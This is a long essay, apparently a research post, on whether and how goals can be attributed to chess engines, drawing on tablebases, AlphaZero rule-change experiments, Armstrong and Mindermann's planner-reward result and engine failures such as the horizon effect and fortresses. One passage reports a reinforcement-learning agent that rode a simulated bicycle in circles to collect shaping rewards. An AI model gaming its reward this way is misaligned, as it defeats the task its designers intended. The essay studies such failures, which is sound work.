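| System | Does a goal shorten the description? | Does the system reach the same outcome despite interference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that always plays the alphabetically first move | No more than stating its rule does | No |
| Random lookup table | No | No, once we vary the opponent |
| Ball in a valley | No more than describing the slope does | Yes if we push it, no if we block it |
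| Thermostat | Hardly more than stating its rule does | Yes, unless we fool the sensor |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents |

A simple test of brevity wrongly accepts "it wants to play the alphabetically first move" as an informative goal for a program that always plays that move, because the description is very short and predicts every move. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses a similar case, an agent that chooses actions beginning with the letter A, and he admits he doesn't know how to exclude it in theory. One way is to compare the goal with the best description that mentions no goal. "It plays the alphabetically first move" is just as short, so "wants to" adds nothing. The test of interference also excludes this goal, because the program does nothing to protect its ability to play alphabetically first moves and will make moves that allow checkmate,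 which prevents it from playing any more of them.

A random lookup table lists every chess position with a legal move chosen by rolling dice. Describing the table takes about 4.9 bits per position, and no goal shortens the description, so by the brevity test it correctly counts as having no goal. The robustness test can mislead here. The table will lose to any competent player from almost any opening, even with an extra rook, but this tendency belongs to the table and its opponent together, and it disappears if the opponent is replaced with another random table. An observer who sees only the games against competent players might wrongly conclude that the table is trying to lose.

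She can't tell from Flint's definition which player was responsible. He thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part of a system is doing the optimising, and compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. But in chess the question has a reasonable answer, because we can replace one player at a time and see which replacement changes the results.

A ball in a valley passes the robustness test, because it rolls back to the bottom when we push it. Flint is willing to call this a weak form of optimisation, and *Defining optimization* also counts such cases as optimisers, but reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class. Robustness alone is too lenient a test for goals. Like the pinball, the ball fails the brevity test because we can already predict where it will go from the slope. Testing a wider range of interference also helps, since a barrier stops the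 ball but a capable robot would lift the ball over it.

A record of whether a thermostat had the heating on or off in each minute of a day takes 1,440 bits. If the receiver has the temperature readings, the rule "it comes on below 20°C" and the goal "it is trying to keep the room at 20°C" each remove nearly all of those bits, so they are equally good on brevity. The goal does better on robustness, because the room returns to 20°C after someone opens and shuts a window. The thermostat is also easy to retarget by turning the dial. But if we put a lamp next to the sensor, the room goes cold, and if we cover the radiator, the thermostat doesn't look for another source of heat. The goal fits only in a very small domain, where the sensor is accurate and the heating works, and outside it the rule is the better description.

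The chess engine passes the brevity test, as the 40 moves showed, because its goal is much simpler to describe than its source code and tens of millions of weights. It also passes the robustness test if its opponent is weak. A top engine will beat most people even if it starts without a knight. Against an equally strong engine it has no advantage, so a test that counts wins would imply that it had stopped optimising, although the program is the same. A fairer test is whether the engine does better than other players would from the same positions against the same opponent.

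The engine survives interference with the board much better than interference with its code, where one wrong bit may crash it. It is also retargetable. If a programmer reverses the sign of the evaluation and of the checkmate scores, the same search will look for ways to lose, assuming that its opponent is trying to lose too.

### What the two tests miss together

If we require a goal to explain the system's behaviour better than any equally simple description without one, and also require the system to reach the outcome despite interference, we reject the alphabetical program, the random table and the ball, but accept the engine. The thermostat is borderline, which seems right because people disagree about it. A system can meet both requirements to different degrees, and researchers have turned related ideas into numerical measures of goal-directedness. There is also a proof that brevity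 can't separate a goal from the planner that pursues it.

One more case passes both tests and still looks wrong. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, searching to the end of the game. The other looks up the right move in a table that covers all 5,478 legal positions. The programs make the same moves, so "it never loses, and wins if the opponent lets it" shortens the description of both equally. Both also cope equally well if someone rearranges the board during a game into another legal position.

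Now suppose we change the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program, given the new rules, plays perfectly again. The table keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone. Shah thinks the purpose of attributing a goal to a system is to predict what it will do in circumstances we haven't yet seen. The goal describes the table only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but it describes the minimax program under other rules too.

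Stockfish would fall somewhere between the two. Its search would apply a new definition of winning wherever it reached the end of the game, but everywhere else it would rely on a network trained on the old one.

Chess has tables of this kind too. Programmers built them by working backwards from checkmate to calculate the result of every ending with up to seven pieces, and an engine can look up its moves in them. Such a table takes up terabytes, and "it wins whenever it can" is a far shorter description of it. The programmers used checkmate as the goal when they calculated the table, but an engine that looks up a move doesn't repeat that calculation.

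## A large utility function or a simple goal: two descriptions of the same moves

A program that looks up its moves in a table and one that searches to the end of the game can play identically, so their moves don't show which one uses a definition of winning. An ordinary engine's moves can also fit two descriptions. In the small tree, the program that checked Black's replies compared −8 with +0.3 and played move B. We can describe it as a perfect one-move planner with a complicated utility function that assigns −8 to A and +0.3 to B. We can also describe it as a limited planner whose utility function is just the payoff. In this second description, it is trying to win, but it searches only as far as Black's reply and estimates the rest by counting pieces.

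The *large-function description* and the *simple-goal description* both predict move B. For Stockfish, the large-function description puts tens of millions of numbers in the utility function. The simple-goal description states the goal in one line, but to predict exact moves it needs the same numbers in its description of the planner, because the engine uses them to estimate its chances of winning.

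### If the evaluation were perfect

If an evaluation function gave the true result of every position under perfect play (+1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins), a program could look one move ahead, pick the best score for its side, and never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. This works because a player to move in a won position always has at least one move that keeps the win; otherwise the position wouldn't have been won. The Chess Programming Wiki likewise notes that an engine with exact values would only need to search to depth 1.

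The scores needn't be exact. If each is less than half a point from the true value, every winning move scores above 0.5 and every drawing move below it, so the program still picks a winning move.

If the evaluation function is perfect, a planner that looks only one move ahead and maximises it chooses among exactly the same moves as a planner with unlimited lookahead that is given only the game's final payoff.

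A table of the true results for all chess positions would be far too large to store, but a programmer could define the same function in a few pages of code that searches every line to the end. That code would be correct, but it would take far too long to run. Stockfish's network is large because it has to approximate the function almost instantly, so its size is a poor reason to think that the engine has a complicated goal.

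The large function is better understood as the simple goal combined with knowledge of chess. An extra queen scores highly because the side with one usually wins. If this is right, changing how the pieces move should change the evaluation even when the payoff stays the same. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules. In one, torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Checkmate still wins, but the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, judged that pawns become "quite powerful". The piece values the researchers estimated from 10,000 games also differed between rule sets.

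### Adding rewards without changing the goal

The same idea has a general form in *reinforcement learning*, where a program adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, the program may take a very long time to find it, so programmers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. This can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in a lecture, quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

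Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four places with a goal at the end. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal gets an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so the program gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this. The pair of steps then gives −2, as it did before the extra reward, and the best policy is again to go straight to the goal.

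Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add this reward to each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. Any policy that is optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other change except rescaling the rewards may make a bad policy optimal.

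For chess we can set γ to 1. When we add up F over a game, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the final potential minus the starting potential is left. If every finished game has a potential of zero, all continuations from a given position gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Suppose the potential is White's lead in material, which starts at zero. White wins a pawn (+1), gives up the queen (−9), and then checkmates, which earns the payoff of +1 and resets the potential from −8 to zero (+8). The total is 1 − 9 + 1 + 8 = +1, the payoff for a win, so the sacrifice doesn't reduce the total. If the programmer forgot to reset the potential at the end, this win would total −7 and a draw with an extra queen would total +9, so the program would have a reason to prefer the draw.

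The theorem is about optimal policies. A perfect planner plays equally well with any potential, but how well a limited planner plays depends heavily on the potential. With a potential of zero everywhere, a one-move planner rates all its moves equally unless one of them ends the game. If the potential is the true result of each position, every move that preserves the result scores zero and every mistake loses 1 or 2 points, so the same planner plays without error. Klassen observes that such a potential would make learning easy, so a programmer might try to approximate it. Programmers do much the same when they write an evaluation function.

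This gives us a way to tell goals from knowledge. Changing a perfect planner's goal would change its moves, but changing the hints would not. By that standard, an evaluation function consists mostly of hints. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that the same numbers can serve as part of the reward or as prior beliefs in a learning program. One learner received the shaping rewards, and another received none but started with the potentials built into its initial estimates. Both made the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour was indistinguishable.

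### Perfect tables that don't make progress

The endgame tables from the previous section give a perfect evaluation of positions with few pieces. To build one, programmers start by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. They then mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this step until no more positions can be marked, and the remaining positions are draws.

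The most widely used tables are the Syzygy tablebases. *Step 3* (2023), a guide to installing them, lists the files for three to five pieces (counting both kings) at 940 MB and those for six pieces at about 150 GB. The six-piece files take up about 160 times as much space, and this rate of growth is why the seven-piece tables take up terabytes.

A program with these tables can look up the result instead of estimating it, but it can still fail to win. Suppose White has a king and rook against a lone king. Nearly every move keeps the win and so gets the same score. A program that plans one move ahead and scores positions only as "win", "draw" or "loss" could move its rook back and forth, with every position correctly marked as won. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, Black can claim a draw.

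The earlier argument showed only that the program never gives up a win. This guarantees an actual win only if the game has to end and the position includes everything that affects the result. One solution is to include the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in the position. If White needs ten more moves to checkmate and has twenty left before a draw, it can waste ten. After that, only moves that make progress still score as wins, so the one-move planner has to choose them.

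The other solution is to store distances. Syzygy tables record the *distance to zeroing*, the number of half-moves until the winning side can force a capture, a pawn move or checkmate. If White is winning and the distance is 15, White can reduce it to 14, and it will be at most 13 after any reply by Black. The number of captures and pawn moves in a game is limited, so repeating this leads to checkmate. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, part of the documentation for the python-chess programming library, gives this as the reason that playing by these distances guarantees the win. It adds that Stockfish does its own calculation and follows the distances only when that isn't enough.

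Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* warns that the tables are not designed to find the fastest checkmate. AlphaZero wasn't trained to find it either. Tomašev and colleagues trained it without discounting, so a win in 100 moves was worth as much as a win in ten. In one game they published, White was clearly winning by move 55 and had a tempting rook check, but AlphaZero played a slower move and gave checkmate on move 112. Under rules that allowed players to capture their own pieces, it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning.

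A spectator who takes such play as evidence that the program wasn't really trying to win has attributed a slightly different goal to it, winning quickly. People usually have that goal, but the payoff AlphaZero was trained on didn't depend on speed.

### Does a table want to win?

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument against crediting a lookup table with the abilities it displays. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine receives a sentence, finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far. This machine could hold a sensible conversation on any topic, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence came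 from its programmers.

One objection is that people could credit the programmers with any machine's intelligence. Block replied that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own. But in his machine, a programmer thought of every clever pun and put it on the list. He compared the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones appears brilliant, but he only copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game.

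We can expose Jones from his scores, without watching him. He always scores exactly one point from the two games, either from a win and a loss or from two draws. If we replace both grandmasters with beginners, he still scores one point, whereas a player who was good at winning would score nearly two.

An endgame table would pass this test, so it isn't like Jones. It also differs from Block's conversation machine, because no programmer thought of the individual moves, many of which would baffle the programmers. If we want to credit something with pursuing the win, the program that calculated the table is a better candidate than the table.

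Dennett's definition of an intentional system, however, depends only on successful prediction, so by that definition the table is trying to win in the positions it covers. Someone who assumes that a table-driven player will win every won ending predicts those results correctly, and learning that the player uses a table would not improve her predictions.

Block was writing about intelligence, so one could accept his argument and still say loosely that a table is "trying" to win. Whether the word fits matters more when the circumstances change. Ben-Yami replied to Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A similar reply works for chess tables, because their moves under new rules would reveal that they are tables, as happened with the tic-tac-toe table. One could add a second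 table for the new rules and a third for the next change, but each would have to be calculated afresh from a new definition of winning, whereas a search program needs only the definition.

### Why behaviour doesn't fix the split

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed mathematically how much freedom there is to move complexity between the utility function and the planner. They were studying how to infer what people want, but their mathematics applies to any policy. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A planner and a reward fit the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, returns the observed policy.

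"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward is compatible with any policy, if we are free to choose the planner that turns one into the other. The proof chooses a planner that ignores its reward and always returns the observed policy. For example, we can say that Stockfish wants to lose and has a planner that plays Stockfish's moves whatever the goal.

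Here are five pairs that all produce Stockfish's moves:

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish's search and network, used to get a high reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| The same, used to get a low reward | −1 for a win, +1 for a loss |
| Plays Stockfish's move whatever the reward is | Always zero |
| Fully rational: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move Stockfish would play, 0 for others |
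| Anti-rational: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move Stockfish would play, 0 for others |

The fully rational planner resembles the maximiser of U in the previous section. It considers only the immediate reward, so the fact that long games offer more points than short ones doesn't affect its choices. The anti-rational planner makes the worst choice at every turn, but its reward is also reversed, so the reversals cancel out.

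Most of these pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them. Their proof starts with the shortest program that specifies any planner and reward that fit the policy. Adding a line that runs the planner on the reward makes the program produce the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward. The pair with zero reward is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits. The same argument covers the fully rational and anti-rational pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair adds only two minus signs, so "trying to win" and "trying to lose, and bad at it" are about equally simple.

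As before, the comparison depends somewhat on the programming language, but this time more games won't help, because the pairs make identical predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time and found that these don't solve the problem either.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that "plays a best move" cuts the record of a game from 196 bits to 40. That finding shows only that the definition of winning belongs somewhere in a short description of the moves. We can put the definition in the reward, or put it in a planner that always plays winning moves and give that planner a reward of zero. The two descriptions take nearly the same number of bits, so we can't conclude from their length that winning is the goal.

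Someone who accepted the reversed pair and wanted to help Stockfish would help it lose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues implying that, if we know nothing about the planner, anything we do to help could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

To choose between the pairs we need assumptions about the planner or the reward that we can't get from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and think that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want. For chess engines, three would be enough to settle the matter in favour of winning:

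- The reward depends only on the result of the game. This excludes rewards for imitating Stockfish's moves.
- The planner responds to its reward, so a different payoff would lead to different moves. This excludes the planner that ignores its reward.
- More computing time makes the planner better at getting what it is after. Engines with more time win more often, so this excludes the reversed pair.

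These assumptions are reasonable for engines because we know how people build and test engines. Equally safe assumptions about people are much harder to find. A common one is that people make random errors but choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann reject it as too strong because many human errors are systematic.

Another option is to look inside the program. In an appendix they describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move either way. Reading her algorithm would show whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls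 when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

This works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest. Programmers can check what the labelled variables in Stockfish's source code do, but a person's brain has no such labels. Plus and minus signs are not a reliable clue by themselves, because many engines use negamax, a form of minimax that scores each position from the point of view of the player to move and reverses the sign at every turn.

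### Changing the engine instead of watching it

With an engine, we can change the planner or the payoff separately and see which description still works.

Giving the engine more search time changes its moves. The large-function description implies that extra time should make no difference, because the engine already maximises its function perfectly one move ahead. To keep that description, we would need a different large function for a second of search, a minute and an hour. In the simple-goal description, the payoff stays the same and the planner searches further ahead.

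With more time, a chess engine's moves get closer to what the payoff requires. This counts against one defence of the large-function description, which is that the engine wants a high piece count as far ahead as it can see. Suppose White can either take a queen for nothing or force checkmate in three moves. A program that looks one move ahead takes the queen. With more time it gives checkmate, because engines score checkmate above any number of pieces. If it wanted pieces, it would use the extra time to postpone checkmate until it had captured everything.

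Tomašev and colleagues' results fit this. When they raised AlphaZero's time from one second to one minute per move, it drew a larger share of its games against itself under every set of rules. In ordinary chess, White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw under perfect play. If they are right, we should expect these results from two limited planners that are both getting better at pursuing the same simple goal.

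Changing the payoff is a more direct test. In stalemate, the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move, and the game is a draw. Tomašev and colleagues trained one version of AlphaZero under a rule that made stalemate a win for the side that forces it. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's move. Moving the king to e6 protects the pawn and leaves Black without a legal move. Any other move loses the pawn. Under the normal rules every move draws, but under the new rule moving to e6 wins at once. Kramnik gives a similar example.

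What an engine does after the change depends on which of its parts have adapted:

| System | One move from stalemate | Stalemate too far ahead to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table computed under the old rules | Treats every move as a draw | Plays as before |
| Engine with the new rule in its search but its old evaluation | Stalemates the opponent | Mostly plays as before |
| Engine retrained under the new rule | Stalemates the opponent | Heads for endings that the new rule makes winnable |

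The first two rows are predictions based on how the systems work. An engine with its old evaluation might turn down an exchange of pieces that leads to a won ending, because its network still scores that ending as a draw. The large-function description predicts this mistake, but the simple-goal description does so only if we add that the engine has a false belief about the ending.

Both descriptions give the right answer for the retrained engine, but the simple-goal description needs much less revision. It needs one changed line in the payoff and new knowledge of endings, whereas the large-function description needs a new set of weights, and the old weights are little help in predicting which scores will change. Two of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann used, the one with a reward for imitating the old moves and the one with a planner that always returns them, don't help predict what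 the new engine will do. The reversed pair still works, because we can reverse the new payoff as easily as the old one, so choosing between winning and losing as the goal still requires the assumption about computing time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses earlier findings that behaviour from several tasks narrows down the possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann would reply that such behaviour needn't help if we know nothing about the planner, since the planner might work differently in each task. The rule change is informative because the researchers kept AlphaZero's design and training settings the same.

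Kramnik found that when AlphaZero was retrained with stalemate counted as a win, its openings and middlegames looked much like ordinary chess, and the main differences were in the endgame. It won 37.2% of its decisive games by stalemate, though Tomašev and colleagues think this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate. Someone who had watched only ordinary chess could have described AlphaZero as trying to win or as trying to give checkmate, and no game would have shown which was right. Under the new rule the two goals lead to different moves, and the program's choices fit the goal of winning.

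## Where "it is trying to win" mispredicts an engine's play

AlphaZero's moves fitted the goal of winning even after researchers changed the rules. But engines with that goal also make moves that no sensible person trying to win would make. Stich objected that an ideally rational agent can't make mistakes at all. With engines we can usually be more specific and predict the mistake from some fact about the program's design.

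### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth can't detect a loss one move beyond that depth. Because of this *horizon effect*, it may give up material to delay a loss that happens anyway. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes a definition that credits the effect to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Hans Berliner.

In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) works through one of Berliner's positions. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn from c5 to c4, and White gets only a pawn for it. The program searches three half-moves (White, Black, White), then follows only captures.

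| Line | What the program sees | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bishop to b3, pawn to c4, bishop takes pawn | Black recaptures and wins the bishop | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| White pawn to e5, Black takes it, bishop to b3 | No more harmful captures | −1 |

In the second line Black can still trap the bishop by pushing the pawn to c4. But that push is the fourth half-move and isn't a capture, so the program never considers it. It compares −1 with −2 and gives up the e-pawn. On the next move the bishop is under the same threat, and the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece to "save" it again.

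You would not predict this from knowing only that the program is trying to win, but a player who knows its search depth can even exploit it. In 1983 Friedel tried a lost position against a popular chess computer. His king could take a black knight stranded in the corner, but Black's king would then have advanced and won with its pawns. So he moved his king away instead. The computer's search found that if Black's king advanced, White would come back for the knight. It put off that loss by pushing a pawn to where White's bishop could take it, and later did the same with a second pawn, which was enough for Friedel to draw.

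In another position from that time, programs missed a win by giving away four pawns to avoid losing a rook. Faster computers have since pushed the search horizon much further away. Friedel wanted readers in 2020 to see the mistake for themselves, but an engine running on a web page won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

### Fortresses

In a *fortress*, the side with less material can hold a draw because the opponent has no way to break in. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post about AI risk, shows one in which White's extra rooks can't achieve anything, so Black can move the king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but the post reports that Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the fifty-move rule comes within reach of its search.

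Two facts about the design predict this. Extra rooks nearly always win, so a network trained on ordinary positions scores them highly. And the draw can be up to a hundred half-moves away, which is too far to search. Stockfish does lower its score as the moves go by, but only gently. A forum contributor, syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, points to the line of code that does it, which amounts to

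adjusted score = score × (1 − n/212)

where n is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. At n = 90, a score of 6 is still about 3.5. The contributor thinks this is sensible, since an engine shouldn't throw away its whole advantage just to avoid a fifty-move draw.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) lists composed positions of this kind, some of which Stockfish judged correctly. In one that it got wrong, Black has a queen, two rooks and a bishop against nothing but pawns. However, the queen, the rooks and Black's own king are packed so tightly behind the pawns that none of them has a legal move, and White draws by leaving them there. (Black also has nine pawns, so the position could never arise in a game.)

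Fortresses occur in real games. In April 2025 Leela, playing Black against Stockfish, gave up its queen to reach one. According to The Spectator's *Man and machine*, Stockfish had evaluated the position as essentially a certain win for White. The post claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions, but this game is evidence against that, as is *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes another game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. A larger network of the same type gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

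Newer versions of Stockfish are probably better at evaluating fortresses. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, it evaluates them "significantly better than previous versions". The notes attribute this to search refinements including *correction history*, which adjusts the network's scores using patterns that turn up during the search. The notes for version 19 don't mention fortresses. Neither set of notes gives example positions, so the current engine may still misjudge the fortress in the post, which anyone could check in a few minutes by running Stockfish on the diagram.

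Selecting for wins left this weakness in place for so long because, as one reader of the post explained, fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't won enough test games to justify the extra code.

### Odd choices in won positions

Stockfish, like AlphaZero, may take an odd route when many moves keep the win. *Syzygy tablebases*, part of its documentation, explains that if the position is in the engine's endgame tables, the engine first selects every move that preserves the win and then searches only among those. If the position isn't in the tables, the engine may still find a winning line that leads into them, and it scores such a line at close to 200 pawns. A queen is worth far less, so the engine may give one up to reach the tables, even though a human would keep the queen and win in the ordinary way.

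Sometimes the cause of a misprediction has nothing to do with chess. In Uski's forum thread *Stockfish can now win KRK ending?*, users discuss a version of Stockfish that had trouble winning with king and rook against king, which most club players can do. Nobody could have predicted this problem from the goal of winning. The developers closed the issue by changing how the program discards old entries from its memory of searched positions.

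In 2020, Leela's developers dealt with slow wins by adding an output that estimates how many moves are left in the game, so that the search can prefer shorter wins.

### Why an engine doesn't set traps

Minimax scores a move by assuming the opponent's best reply, so a trap gets no credit for the chance that the opponent will fall for it. Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two moves. A quiet move gives it an expected score of 0.05 whatever the opponent does. A trap gives it 0.6 if the opponent plays the natural reply and 0 if she finds the right one. Minimax scores the trap at 0, so the engine plays the quiet move. But if 60% of opponents would fall for the trap, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, about seven times that of the quiet move.

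Brunetti and Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, disagree about a real position in which Black is lost and can either give up a rook or make a king move that allows a brilliant forced checkmate. Brunetti preferred to give up the rook, because the king move risks immediate mate and Black is losing anyway. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds-playing programs, replied that giving up the rook is like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the mate. He would rather have a 1% chance of saving the game than a 0.001% chance.

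This matters little when the opponent is weak enough. The blogger titotal describes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* losing about 20 games in a row to an ordinary Stockfish that started without a rook. But a much stronger amateur commented on the LessWrong copy of the post that they had beaten Stockfish at the same handicap on their first try.

### Engines trained to give odds

Leela's volunteers have built versions of the engine for playing *odds*, which means starting without some of one's pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes retraining the network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine imitating strong human play. The retrained network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

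They also changed the search. Ordinary Leela's search gives more and more of its visits to the opponent's best reply, so in the example above the trap's average might start near 0.36 but would sink towards zero. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed freezing the shares. After a set number of visits to one of the opponent's positions, the search keeps choosing replies in the same proportions as before, however bad they turn out to be. The engine can then look deeper for itself without crediting the opponent with the same depth. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

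| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions from 800 to 20,000 made the engine win less often. This counts against the assumption that more computing time makes a planner better at achieving its goal, which was used earlier to rule out "trying to lose, and bad at it". An observer who saw only the 800 and 20,000 rows for ordinary search might draw the wrong conclusion about the engine's goal. The assumption is safe only if the opponent plays roughly as the search predicts.

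The odds versions now beat very strong players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Every human who won had a move accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating Leela in a series of fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won, by 20 to 14. Leela often steered towards blocked positions where the human couldn't make progress without giving material back.

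### What a contempt setting changes

A *contempt* setting makes an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents. Stockfish had one until its developers removed it in June 2021. Nicolet wrote in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021) that they had tried hard to make it work with the neural network but "nothing really worked".

Leela has two relevant settings, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes. DrawScore changes the value of a draw, and at −1 a draw is as bad for White as a loss. Contempt leaves the payoff alone and uses the difference in Elo ratings to adjust the forecast of wins, draws and losses. Suppose White has a solid move and a sharp one:

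| Move | Win / draw / loss | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if a draw counts as −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid | 30% / 60% / 10% | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sharp | 45% / 20% / 35% | +0.10 | −0.10 |

By default, Leela would choose the solid move. With DrawScore at −1, it would choose the sharp one. With the normal payoff, a high Contempt setting might also make it choose the sharp move, if the adjusted win/draw/loss forecasts were 65/20/15 for the sharp move (+0.50) and 40/55/5 for the solid one (+0.35). A spectator who saw the sharp move couldn't tell whether the operator had changed the engine's goal or its estimate of the opponent.

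A lost position would better show whether the engine rates a draw above a loss, because otherwise it would have no reason to take a draw. The odds versions of Leela generally allow a draw by repetition when they are far behind. This suggests that they still rate a draw above a loss, and that they differ from ordinary Leela in how they predict the opponent will play.

### Adding false beliefs

We could try to save the one-goal description by adding a mistaken belief. For example, we could say that an engine that sets no traps is trying to win, but "it believes its opponent is perfect".

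This works well for traps. It fits in one sentence, applies to every game, and predicts behaviour the observer hasn't seen yet, such as the engine passing up a good swindle against a beginner. It also helps explain Joshi's odd result, because a longer search brings the replies Leela predicts closer to perfect ones.

But it is not quite right. Berliner's program gave up its pawn because it overlooked the push to c4, which a perfect opponent would see. "It expects its opponent to see what it sees" covers both cases.

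To predict how the odds versions of Leela play, we have to attribute a different belief to them. The Jerusalem report suggests that Leela "assumes" its opponent is good enough to score 50% at the given handicap. If so, it should settle for an early draw when the opening goes badly, even against someone it would probably beat later, and it often did. Weaker players accepted these draws while stronger ones played on, which, according to the report, is why Leela's performance rating rose against better opposition. We shouldn't take the word "belief" too literally. A person who kept beating a weak opponent would stop offering easy draws, but Leela's assumption comes from its training and settings and doesn't change with its results.

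Adding beliefs explains very little about the horizon effect. If we say that the program believed the pawn move would save its bishop, and then believed the same of the rook sacrifice, we are inferring each belief from the move it is supposed to explain. A belief specific enough to single out one move takes at least as many bits to state as the move itself, so the description gets no shorter. To predict such beliefs, we would have to know that the program looks three half-moves ahead and then follows captures, and from that we could work out the move directly.

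Fortresses are an intermediate case. If Stockfish displays a large advantage in a drawn position, "it believes it is winning" predicts that it will avoid repeating moves and keep manoeuvring. In the game from April 2025, The Spectator Australia follows White's queen and rooks through 32 more moves after Black set up the fortress. But this description doesn't predict which other fortresses Stockfish will misjudge, or that its score will fall slowly at first and then sharply.

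When an engine is slow to finish a won game, a false belief may not explain the delay, because the engine may correctly evaluate the position as winning.

A good check is to write the belief down before the next game and test it on positions other than the one that suggested it. If we have to change it every time the engine surprises us, it only describes moves we have already seen.

### Which questions need the design

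Knowing that an engine is trying to win, and knowing its rating, is enough to forecast the result of a match from the normal starting position, but not to predict which win it will choose, which drawn positions it will misjudge or how it will behave when it is losing. Some errors can be understood only by looking inside the network. Leela's network, for example, sometimes finds a winning move partway through its calculation and then overrides it.

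When the engine gives odds, predicting even the result takes more than knowing its goal. The Elo formula doesn't account for a missing queen, and Joshi's figures show that a search that is stronger at ordinary chess can be weaker at odds games. An opponent can learn how the engine plays at odds from practice games, without reading its source code. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and said afterwards that the many one-minute games he had played against the queen-odds version had helped him.

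## What is represented inside a chess-playing network

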